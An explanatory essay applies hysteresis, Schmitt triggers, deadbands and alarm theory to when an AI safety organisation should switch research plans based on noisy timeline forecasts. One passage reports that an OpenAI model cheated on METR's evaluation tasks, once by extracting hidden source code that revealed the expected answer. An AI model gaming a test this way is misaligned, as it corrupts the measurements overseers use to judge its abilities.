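# Two-threshold rules for switching AI safety strategy: what deadbands, Schmitt triggers and sequential tests suggest

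## Why a single threshold makes decisions flip back and forth

A two-threshold rule changes state when a signal rises above one level and changes back only when the signal falls below a second, lower level. Engineers use such rules in thermostats, electronic circuits and factory alarms. The rules suit any choice between two options that depends on an unsteady signal. Organisations working on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) face such a choice repeatedly. If very capable AI is only a few years away, they should favour work that produces results quickly. If it is further away, slower work such as basic theory or training new researchers becomes more attractive. The evidence on AI timelines (forecasts of when such systems will arrive) is noisy, and an organisation that changes plan every time the evidence shifts will finish little of either kind of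 work.

### The comparator and the Schmitt trigger

The problem is easiest to see in a comparator, a circuit that compares an input voltage with a fixed reference and gives one of two outputs depending on which is higher. Suppose the reference is 2.5 volts. The input climbs slowly, by 0.05 volts between readings, and random noise shifts each reading by up to 0.12 volts. The circuit is "on" when it registers a high input. The table below lists eight made-up readings, and its last column shows whether a circuit with two thresholds would be on.

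| Reading | Input without noise (V) | Input with noise (V) | One threshold: 2.5 V | Two thresholds: on above 2.7 V, off below 2.3 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 2.33 | off | off |
| 2 | 2.40 | 2.42 | off | off |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.53 | on | off |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.46 | off | off |
| 5 | 2.55 | 2.58 | on | off |
| 6 | 2.60 | 2.48 | off | off |
| 7 | 2.65 | 2.63 | on | off |
| 8 | 2.70 | 2.74 | on | on |

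Without noise, the input would cross 2.5 volts once, but with noise, the one-threshold circuit changes state five times. This rapid switching caused by noise near a threshold is called chattering. Walker (2021), in *Solving Top Comparator Challenges*, a technical article from the chip maker Texas Instruments, stresses that a chattering comparator isn't broken. Its output is correct for each reading, but noise keeps moving the readings from one side of the threshold to the other. Slow signals, such as battery voltages or temperatures, are the most prone to chattering because they stay near the threshold longer, which gives noise more chances to push them across it. Chattering can have serious effects on whatever the comparator controls. For instance, it can make a power converter start up and shut down repeatedly.

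The circuit in the last column is a Schmitt trigger. On the same readings it switches once, at reading 8. A later dip to 2.48 volts would leave it on, because it turns off only below 2.3 volts. The voltages come from *Comparator With and Without Hysteresis Circuit* (Miyagawa, 2018), a design note that runs both kinds of circuit on one noisy input.

Adding a second threshold takes one extra resistor. In Miyagawa's circuit, two equal resistors between a 5-volt supply and ground hold the reference at 2.5 volts. A third, larger resistor connects the output back to that reference, raising it to 2.7 volts when the output is at 5 volts and lowering it to 2.3 when the output is at 0. (A high input produces a low output in this wiring, so "on" here means an output of 0 volts.) When a rising input passes 2.7 volts, the output drops to 0 and the reference drops to 2.3. The input is then 0.4 volts above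 the reference, so noise of a tenth of a volt can't switch the output back.

Engineers call this positive feedback because the output feeds back into the circuit and reinforces the change just made. In a Texas Instruments blog post, an engineer compares it to the spring in a toggle switch, which snaps the lever over once it passes the middle. The feedback also gives the circuit a very small memory, because the position of the reference records only which way the circuit last switched.

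Otto Schmitt built the Schmitt trigger in the 1930s, as a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis, while studying how impulses travel along squid nerves. According to the Bakken Museum's *Schmitt Trigger*, he modeled it on a nerve, which copes with electrical noise by switching on when its input rises past one level and off when the input falls past another. The museum owns the 1937 prototype, which was first called the "nerve computer". Schmitt never patented the circuit, and he left many of his later inventions unpatented. In the memorial tribute *Otto H. Schmitt*, Schwan and Geselowitz (2002) write that he told Geselowitz that RCA had infringed one of his earlier patents and that he couldn't afford the $20,000 a lawsuit would have cost.

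### Hysteresis and deadband

The trigger's memory is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's present state depends on past inputs as well as the present one. If a Schmitt trigger's input is now 2.6 volts, an engineer can't tell whether the circuit is on without knowing which threshold the input crossed last.

The range between the two thresholds is called the deadband, but sources define the term differently. Electropedia's *dead band* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a range within which changes in the input produce no measurable change in the output. Alarm engineers use the term slightly differently, for the distance a reading must travel back from the alarm limit before the alarm clears, as in EEMUA's *Alarm Deadband*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users. EEMUA's glossary also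 lists the other meaning, on a separate page. In *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents running a simulated chemical plant, alarms sound at a limit L and clear below L − h, and the gap h is called "hysteresis".

Two examples show how the meanings of "deadband" differ. A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling might run neither between 20 and 24 degrees, whatever the temperature was an hour ago. This deadband is a range with no response, and it needs no memory. An alarm whose reading is between its clearing level and its limit may be sounding or silent, depending on which of the two the reading crossed last. A two-threshold rule has the alarm's kind of deadband, where the rule leaves the current state unchanged.

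### An organisation with a noisy forecast

For an AI safety organisation, the equivalent of the voltage is a forecast. Each quarter it records its timeline signal, which is its probability that AI will be able to automate AI research within five years. A high signal favours the short-horizon plan, made up of work that pays off within about two years, while a low signal favours the long-horizon plan, made up of work that needs five years or more.

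Suppose the organisation has a single threshold at 50 per cent, following the short-horizon plan when its probability is above that and the long-horizon plan when it is below. It starts on the long-horizon plan and records these (constructed) quarterly probabilities over two years: 48, 53, 47, 52, 55, 49, 54 and 46 per cent. It therefore switches plans in the second, third, fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth quarters. After these six switches it is back on the long-horizon plan, having never followed either plan for more than two consecutive quarters.

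The same organisation could instead start the short-horizon plan at an on threshold of 60 per cent and end it at an off threshold of 40 per cent. Every reading would then stay in the deadband between the two thresholds, and the number of switches would fall from six to zero.

As with the engineer's 2.6 volts, the result depends on the starting state. An organisation that had begun the two years on the short-horizon plan would have stayed on it throughout, given the same readings. Two funders could therefore agree about every forecast and still spend their money differently. This would be irrational if switching were free, but abandoning half-finished projects is a certain loss. When the probability is near 50 per cent, there is only a weak reason to prefer either plan, so the loss from staying on the slightly worse one is small. This defence weakens as the thresholds move apart. With an off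 threshold of 20 per cent and an on threshold of 80, an organisation on the long-horizon plan would stay on it at 79 per cent, but could no longer justify this by saying that the evidence is balanced.

Software that raises alarms based on predicted probabilities has the same problem. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) considers systems that monitor a business process step by step and raise an alarm when the predicted probability of a bad outcome passes a threshold. The basic version raises an alarm after a single reading above the threshold, even if the probability drops back at the next step and stays down. The paper's remedy is to wait for several consecutive readings above the threshold. This is a delay timer, which an organisation can use alongside a second threshold or instead of one.

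### The two errors, and two reasons for a gap

Every rule of this kind can go wrong in two ways. It can make a false switch, which is a switch made when the underlying situation has not changed, or it can respond late to a real change. The time between a real change and the switch that answers it is the detection delay. Statisticians who study change detection use nearly the same pair. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as declaring a change before it has happened, and sets the goal of detecting changes as early as possible under a limit on false alarms. Both parts of that goal are needed, because an organisation could avoid any delay when timelines shorten by adopting the short-horizon plan on its first day and never leaving it, or avoid all false switches by never switching.

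Lowering a single threshold detects a change sooner but makes false alarms more likely. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated noisy observations whose average shifted at observation 500 by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation (the usual measure of its spread), which is too little to see by eye. They kept a running score of the evidence for a change and raised an alarm when it reached a threshold. A threshold of 2 caught the shift 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but it had already set off a false alarm at observation 112. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 observations are a two-month delay if readings are daily; if they are quarterly, the delay is fifteen years. These figures come from one simulated series with a very small shift, so they aren't a forecast for timeline signals. But they do suggest that,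 when a change is small compared with the noise, a rule based on quarterly readings can't both detect it quickly and rarely raise false alarms.

The Schmitt trigger switched less often, but it also switched late. In the table, it came on four readings after the noise-free voltage reached 2.5. With quarterly readings, that delay would be a year, half the time in which the short-horizon plan is meant to produce results. Worse, if the organisation's true probability climbs from 50 to 57 per cent and stays there, a two-threshold rule with an on threshold of 60 may not respond until noise pushes a reading above 60.

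Widening the gap between the thresholds makes false switches rarer, but each one lasts longer. Suppose the true level is 50 per cent throughout and one freak reading of 61 makes the organisation switch to the short-horizon plan. With a single threshold, the next reading below 50 would reverse the mistake, but with two thresholds the organisation stays on that plan until a reading falls below 40. Counting only switches therefore makes the two-threshold rule look better than it is, and a fair comparison also counts the quarters spent on the wrong plan.

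Noise is only one reason to accept these drawbacks. Analog Devices' *Curing Comparator Instability with Hysteresis* adds that controllers use a gap between thresholds to keep pumps, furnaces and motors from starting and stopping too often. Even with a perfect thermometer, a furnace with a single set point would heat the room to that temperature, shut off, and start again as soon as the room cooled slightly, all day long. Switching is also disruptive for a safety organisation, where it means dropped projects, broken commitments to grantees, and staff hired for work that no longer exists.

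The two reasons for a gap need different remedies. Better forecasting, or averaging several readings, reduces noise and so weakens the first reason, but neither makes it cheaper to close down a research programme. Walker recommends filtering the input together with hysteresis, and warns that filtering delays the signal. A gap doesn't always cure chattering, either. In a practice question from ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, a deadband of 1 per cent on a pressure alarm is too narrow because the noise is larger than that. A deadband of 10 per cent also fails, because the alarm wouldn't clear until the pressure had fallen below its normal operating level.

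### How much evidence it takes to cross the gap

The quarterly probability should change when evidence arrives. The size of the change depends partly on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose an AI system passes a demanding research test this quarter, and the organisation judges that this result had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if timelines are short and a 40 per cent chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of short timelines. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result, however exciting, should not change the probability.

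The posterior probability is the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence has been taken into account. The simplest way to compute it is in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

At 50 per cent the prior odds are 1, so the test result raises them to 1.5, and the posterior probability is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 per cent. That equals the on threshold but does not exceed it, so the organisation stays on its long-horizon plan. A second result of equal strength would raise the odds to 2.25 and the probability to about 69 per cent, and the organisation would start its short-horizon plan. The second result has to be separate evidence, not another news story about the same test.

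The same arithmetic shows how much evidence it takes to cross the deadband. Moving from 40 to 60 per cent takes the odds from 2/3 to 3/2, a combined likelihood ratio of 2.25, so two results like the one above are enough to move the organisation across. That is a fairly modest amount of evidence for a gap of twenty percentage points. Crossing a single threshold at 50 per cent takes far less. An organisation at 49 per cent reaches 51 on a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, which means news only 8 per cent more probable if timelines are short than if they are long, and almost any quarter will bring some news like that.

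## Choosing a timeline signal and measuring its noise

An organisation can forecast its own timeline signal each quarter or adopt a number that someone else publishes. Either signal has to meet four requirements. It has to be updated regularly, because a quarterly rule can't be applied in a quarter with no reading. Its definition has to stay fixed, because a change in how it is calculated may move it across a threshold. It has to be able to reach both thresholds, or it can't trigger both switches. And the organisation has to know roughly how large the signal's errors are, because a move smaller than the usual error is a poor reason to change plan. None of the public candidates meets all four requirements.

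### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives each model a large set of software tasks and records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the results, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve:

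chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended, and it applies only to the kinds of task in METR's collection.

METR expanded that collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, when it released version 1.1 of its estimates (METR 2026). The horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. An organisation with an on threshold of three hours would have started its short-horizon plan because METR had changed its tasks. Rescaling the threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the new tasks affected each model differently. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model,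 rose by only 11 per cent, and the horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

The time horizon's growth rate looks like a steadier signal than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every model's horizon by a similar amount, so it mostly cancels in comparisons between models.

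But the doubling time depends heavily on which years METR fits. The last column of this table shows how long growth from 12 hours to 160 hours, about a month of human work, would take at each version 1.1 rate.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, version 1.1 (days) | From 12 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 16 months |
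| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 11 months |

An organisation whose short-horizon plan needs two years to work could use the first and last rows to justify opposite plans. It should therefore write down the starting year before it looks at the results. Doublings can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

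A worse problem is that the signal has little room left to rise. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already near that ceiling at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little evidence of where its limit lay. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One of the original study's main authors similarly complained, in METR's January 2026 note on its limitations, that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

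The interval does exaggerate the noise in comparisons between models. METR calculates it by resampling the tasks, so it describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that error, so their ranking is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest.

In June 2026, the scoring of cheating affected one test result more than sampling error did. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If an organisation had an on threshold of 24 hours, its decision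 would depend entirely on how cheating was scored.

METR also revises old readings. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In the post explaining the correction, METR also tried other reasonable analysis choices. Leaving out tasks whose solutions are public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which the model did very well. Thresholds only 20 per cent apart would not protect against revisions of this size.

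The readings also arrive irregularly. METR added several models to its page in February 2026, one in May and none in June or July. By mid-August the page still had no value for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR does not promise to cover every release, citing limited capacity.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks let the signal measure more capable models, but they also change its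 definition again. An organisation that uses the time horizon would have to track both versions for a few quarters before moving its thresholds to the new one.

### Readings from inside AI companies

The running example's signal is about the automation of AI research, which AI companies can observe more directly than METR's tasks can measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight hours.

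These rates have plenty of room to rise, but they depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents' ability. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, the average would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI also chooses when to publish, and a company that knew about the rule could time its reports to suit its own interests.

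Data of this kind can also conflict with the time horizon. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. An organisation that used this measure as its signal would start its short-horizon plan later than one that used METR's.

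METR also spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main result, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and nobody has promised to repeat the assessment each quarter. A report like this can change an organisation's own probability a great deal, but it can't serve as the signal.

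### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive avoid several of these problems. They have no ceiling, and a forecaster can produce one every quarter whether or not anyone has tested a new model. Two public sources are obvious candidates. Metaculus, a website, combines the predictions of many volunteers and displays their median, the date they collectively think AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasters' own medians.

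In the first half of 2026, the Metaculus median moved later and the AI Futures medians moved earlier. An organisation in the middle of its deadband would have approached its on threshold if it followed AI Futures and its off threshold if it followed Metaculus. With thresholds close together, the AI Futures signal might have triggered the short-horizon plan and the Metaculus signal might have ended it, even though both groups of forecasters had access to the same news.

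This is partly because the two sources forecast different things. The Metaculus question about the first general AI system includes a robotics test, while AI Futures concentrates on the automation of coding and AI research, which is more relevant to a decision about research strategy. But the AI Futures forecasts come from a few people who share many assumptions, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right. Averaging the two sources would not solve the problem, because opposite moves cancel out, leaving a flat average that hides a growing disagreement.

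A median arrival date can also move later just because time passes, which makes it awkward to compare with a threshold. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 13 per cent chance that the technology arrives in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The median is then about five years away. If the technology doesn't arrive that year, the median is still about five years away, so the median date has moved a year later although the forecaster has learned nothing about the rate of progress. The running example's signal, the probability of arrival within the next five years, stays at about 50 per cent throughout that year, which makes it a better signal for a switching rule.

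### When a move is news

After a stray voltage reading, the next one tends to fall back because its noise is different, but a rational forecaster's probability has no such tendency. If p is her probability of some event today and p′ is her probability next quarter, then the average value of p′, given everything she knows today, is p. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The property holds because a forecaster at 50 per cent who expects to be at 60 next quarter already has grounds for saying 60 now. She may still think the next evidence is equally likely to take her to 40 or to 60, since those average 50.

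A rational forecaster's probabilities shouldn't predictably drift in one direction or return to an old level. A jump from 48 to 64 per cent is as likely to understate the final answer as to overstate it, so waiting for it to settle down wastes time.

The property holds only for a fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2031. For the forecaster with the 13 per cent yearly chance, the probability of arrival by a date five years away starts at 50 per cent. One year later, it is 100 per cent if the technology has arrived (a 13 per cent chance) and about 43 per cent if it hasn't. The weighted average is still 50 per cent. Anyone who looks only at years in which the technology doesn't arrive will see a steady decline and may mistake it for an error. An organisation that wants to check its forecasters should therefore ask them for a fixed-date probability as well as the five-year one used in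 the rule.

A plausible case of news came in November 2026. A week after METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he had updated strongly towards shorter timelines, because he thought AI was already better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development until they far exceed human abilities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

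A rule that treated these moves as noise would have delayed the response to real information. But people can overreact to a dramatic report, particularly when they can't see its best evidence. To judge how far to trust large moves, an organisation needs a record of how its forecasters usually behave.

### A test for excess movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), turned the martingale property into a test. It compares two quantities that anyone can calculate from a series of probabilities for a fixed event:

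movement = the sum of the squared changes, (p′ − p)²

fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end

The expression p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the forecaster is at 50 per cent, and is zero when she is certain either way. For a rational forecaster, the sum of the squared changes in p equals the total fall in p(1 − p) on average. At each step, the next forecast p′ averages to p, so the expected squared change and the expected fall in p(1 − p) both equal the average of p′² minus p². Intuitively, a forecaster should move a lot only if she is learning a lot, and a forecaster who is learning should end up more certain.

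The table applies the test to three invented series. The first repeats the eight probabilities from the previous section, now treated as forecasts for a fixed date.

| Quarterly probabilities (%) | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 53, 47, 52, 55, 49, 54, 46 | 0.0220 | 0.0012 |
| 48, 49, 47, 64, 62, 63, 60, 72 | 0.0452 | 0.0480 |
| 48, 51, 54, 58, 61, 65, 68, 72 | 0.0084 | 0.0480 |

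In the first series, the forecaster moved 18 times as much as the fall in her uncertainty would justify, a pattern that indicates noise or overreaction. The second series has the largest jumps, but they look like responses to news because the total movement nearly matches the fall in uncertainty. The third series is the smoothest, but its seven rises in a row suggest that the forecaster absorbs evidence too slowly. An organisation that noticed this could predict her next move and should act on it early.

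The test can also be used to estimate the noise. Suppose each reading is a rational belief plus a random error that is independent from quarter to quarter. Every change then contains two errors, and each adds its variance to the expected movement. The first series has seven changes and therefore fourteen errors. Dividing its excess of 0.0208 by fourteen gives a variance of about 0.0015, or a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points per reading.

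An estimate from eight readings is rough because the equality holds only on average, and even a perfectly rational forecaster will sometimes meet evidence that points one way and then the other. It's better to pool many series, for instance by having the same staff forecast twenty shorter questions about AI and adding up the movement and the fall in uncertainty across all of them. The test also can't separate random error from systematic overreaction. If several staff members forecast independently on the same day, the spread of their answers gives a second estimate of how noisy one person's reading is.

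### What smoothing costs

The usual remedy for a noisy signal is to average the last few readings. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes Under Stochastic Switching*, worked out the price. In their model the world is in one of two regimes, and each regime has its own average signal. An observer sees that average plus noise, takes the mean of the last m readings, and picks the regime whose average is nearer. If the noise is independent from reading to reading, the chance of picking the wrong regime is at most

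single-regime error + s × (m − 1)/2

where s is the chance of a switch in any one quarter. The single-regime error is the chance of a mistake when all m readings come from the same regime, and it shrinks as the window grows. The second term grows with the window, because a longer window is more likely to mix readings from before and after a switch.

The half in that term comes from a symmetry. The average of a five-quarter window has the same distribution whether two low-regime readings precede three high-regime ones or the three high ones come first. The observer is therefore equally likely to answer "high" in both cases, but that answer is right only in the first, where the window ends in the high regime. Averaged over all positions and both directions of a switch, the observer is wrong exactly half the time.

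In a hard but realistic case, the signal averages 45 per cent when timelines are long and 55 per cent when they are short, and its noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the gap between the averages. The chance of a switch between long and short timelines is 5 per cent a quarter, or about one switch every five years.

| Window (quarters) | Single-regime error | Cost of switches | Upper bound on error |
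|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 5.0% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 10.0% | 23.2% |
| 8 | 7.9% | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| 12 | 4.2% | 27.5% | 31.7% |

The best window is five quarters, but the organisation could still misjudge the regime almost 25 per cent of the time. A three-year window has a worse upper bound on this error rate than no smoothing. Pambukyan and Nersisyan also prove a lower limit on the error rate, which here is about 19 per cent if the chance of a switch doesn't depend on how long the regime has lasted.

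The window length doesn't need to be exact. An organisation that wrongly believed the switch rate was 2.5 per cent would choose eight quarters, and one that believed it was 10 per cent would choose two, giving bounds of 25.4 and 26.5 per cent respectively. Giving recent readings more weight also helps. An exponentially weighted average does this by counting each older reading for a fixed fraction less than the next. When switches are rare and the noise follows a bell curve, it makes at most 1.39 times as many errors as the best possible method, while a plain average makes about twice as many.

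Whether the noise is independent matters more than any of this. If METR's tasks overstate every model's ability, five readings from those tasks will all be too high, and so will their average. Forecasters who rely on the same flawed report also share an error.

Smoothing is also harmful when a series already passes the test for excess movement. In the second of the three invented series, the raw probability crosses an "on" threshold of 60 per cent at the fourth reading, but its five-quarter average doesn't cross it until the eighth, a year later. A delay timer would also make the rule wait.

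Reducing the error in each reading helps more than averaging over more readings. If that error were 3.9 points, as estimated from the first series, and the ten-point gap between regimes and the switch rate stayed the same, the best window would be two quarters and the bound would fall to about 6 per cent.

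## Setting the gap between thresholds and the waiting time

To choose how far apart to set its thresholds and how many readings to wait for before it acts, an organisation needs to know roughly how large the errors in its timeline signal can get and whether an error in one quarter tends to carry over into the next.

### Errors with a known limit

Suppose a reading is always within e of the true value, which is what the organisation would record if it made no errors. The on threshold is U, the off threshold is L, and the gap between them is G = U − L.

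When the rule switches on, the reading is above U, so the true value is above U − e. When the rule later switches off, the reading is below L, so the true value is below L + e. Between the two switches, the true value must have fallen by more than

(U − e) − (L + e) = G − 2e

If the gap is wider than 2e, this is positive, so noise alone can't cause a switch and its reversal. The same argument, with the directions reversed, covers a rule that switches off and then on again.

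This also limits how often the rule can switch. If the true value moves by at most r per period, opposite switches are at least (G − 2e)/r periods apart. And since every switch after the first needs its own real movement of more than G − 2e,

number of switches ≤ 1 + total true movement / (G − 2e)

where the total movement counts rises and falls alike.

With an on threshold of 60 per cent and an off threshold of 35 per cent, suppose readings err by at most 8 points and the true probability moves by at most 3 points a quarter. Then G − 2e is 25 − 16 = 9, and 9/3 = 3, so at least three quarters must pass between a switch and its reversal. In the worst case, a true value of 52.1 is read as 60.1, which starts the short-horizon plan. Three quarters later the true value could be as low as 43.1, but the lowest possible reading would be 35.1, just above the off threshold, so the plan could end in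 the fourth quarter at the earliest.

If the true value moved by 40 points in total over five years, the organisation would switch at most five times, because 1 + 40/9 is about 5.4. It might switch fewer times, since a steady climb of 40 points would start the short-horizon plan once and never end it. A single threshold sets no such limit, and the organisation could switch every quarter if the true value stayed within 8 points of it.

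The gap is 2e because the first switch may itself be a mistake. An error of 8 points upwards may start the short-horizon plan and an error of 8 points downwards may then end it, so the gap has to cover both errors. A gap of e would be enough if the true value were above the upper threshold when the plan started. As Naghoosi explains in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (2011), a University of Alberta thesis on industrial alarms, an alarm stays on if the true measurement is above the limit and the noise is smaller than the deadband.

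The result doesn't require errors to be independent from one quarter to the next, so it applies to signals with persistent errors. It also works for proportional errors. Reasonable changes in METR's analysis moved one model's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7, a factor of 1.7. If errors could multiply or divide any horizon by that much, the on threshold would have to be more than 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9, times the off threshold, so thresholds of 12 hours and 4 hours would be far enough apart.

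A wider gap between the thresholds slows the response. With thresholds of 60 and 35 and errors of up to 8 points, the organisation is certain to be on the short-horizon plan only when the true value is above 68, and on the long-horizon plan only when it is below 27. If the true value starts at 50 and rises by 3 points a quarter, it takes six quarters to reach 68, and unlucky errors could delay the switch until then.

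### Random errors

Most signals have no firm limit on their errors. The previous section estimated a standard deviation of 3.9 points for one noisy forecaster's errors. If they follow a bell curve, about one reading in 25 will be off by more than 8 points, or roughly one every six years.

Engineers who design industrial alarms deal with random errors all the time, and have good reason to worry about alarms that sound too often. In the ten minutes before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, two operators had to respond to 275 alarms, according to a second Alberta thesis, *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013).

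Both theses model an alarm with two thresholds as a chain with two states, on and off. Suppose nothing is wrong at the plant. Let p1 be the chance that a reading is above the on threshold and p2 the chance that it is below the off threshold. At each reading, a silent alarm turns on with probability p1 and a sounding alarm turns off with probability p2. In the long run, the alarm must turn on as often as it turns off. If it is on for a fraction F of the time, then

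(1 − F) × p1 = F × p2, which gives F = p1/(p1 + p2)

F is the false-alarm rate, the share of time the alarm is wrongly on. Each side of the first equation equals the number of times per reading that the alarm wrongly turns on, which is p1p2/(p1 + p2).

If the true value is 0 and the noise follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then a single threshold at 2 gives a p1 of 2.3 per cent, and the alarm is wrongly on 2.3 per cent of the time. Lowering the off threshold to −1 leaves p1 unchanged but cuts p2 from 97.7 to 15.9 per cent, so the alarm is wrongly on 12.5 per cent of the time. False alarms become only slightly rarer, starting about once every 50 readings instead of once every 45, because a lower off threshold doesn't stop an unusually high reading from turning the alarm on. Each false alarm also lasts longer, 6.3 readings on average instead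 of 1.

A gap works much better than a single threshold when the true value is near the thresholds. Naghoosi shows that chattering is worst when the alarm is equally likely to be on or off. With a single threshold, this happens when the true value is exactly at the threshold, and the alarm turns on once every 4 readings. With a gap of three standard deviations, it happens when the true value is in the middle of the deadband, and the alarm turns on once every 30 readings.

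The alarm can also be wrongly silent. Suppose the situation has changed and the alarm should be on. Let q2 be the chance that a reading is now above the on threshold and q1 the chance that it is below the off threshold. The missed-alarm rate, the share of time the alarm is wrongly off, is q1/(q1 + q2) by the same argument as before. Adnan also derives the average detection delay, counted in readings, with zero meaning that the alarm is on at the first reading after the change:

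expected delay = [p1q1 + p2(1 − q2)] / [q2(p1 + p2)]

The derivation starts with the first reading after the change. The alarm is off after that reading if it was wrongly on and the reading fell below the off threshold, or if it was already off and the reading did not pass the on threshold. The probability of this is [p1q1 + p2(1 − q2)]/(p1 + p2). If the alarm is off, each later reading turns it on with probability q2, so the remaining wait averages 1/q2 readings.

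The formula can give a short average delay for a bad design. In one of Adnan's examples, with an on threshold of 1.5, widening the gap from 1 to 4 cuts the average delay from 0.65 readings to 0.08. But the wider gap puts the off threshold at −2.5, which normal readings almost never reach, so the alarm is already on more than 90 per cent of the time before anything goes wrong.

An organisation can reduce both kinds of error by raising the on threshold and lowering the off threshold. In the previous section's two regimes, the signal averages 45 per cent when timelines are long and 55 per cent when they are short, and the regime has a 5 per cent chance of changing each quarter. Here the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. Because the thresholds are symmetric, the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates are equal. The first two columns of figures come from the alarm formulas, and the last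 two from adding the regime changes to the chain.

| Thresholds (on / off) | False-alarm rate | Average delay (quarters) | Switches per 100 quarters | Time on the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 10.6% | 0.1 | 22 | 10.6% |
| 52 / 48 | 4.9% | 0.3 | 12 | 5.9% |
| 54 / 46 | 2.0% | 0.7 | 7 | 4.9% |
| 56 / 44 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 5 | 7.1% |
| 60 / 40 | 0.1% | 8.5 | 3 | 23.0% |

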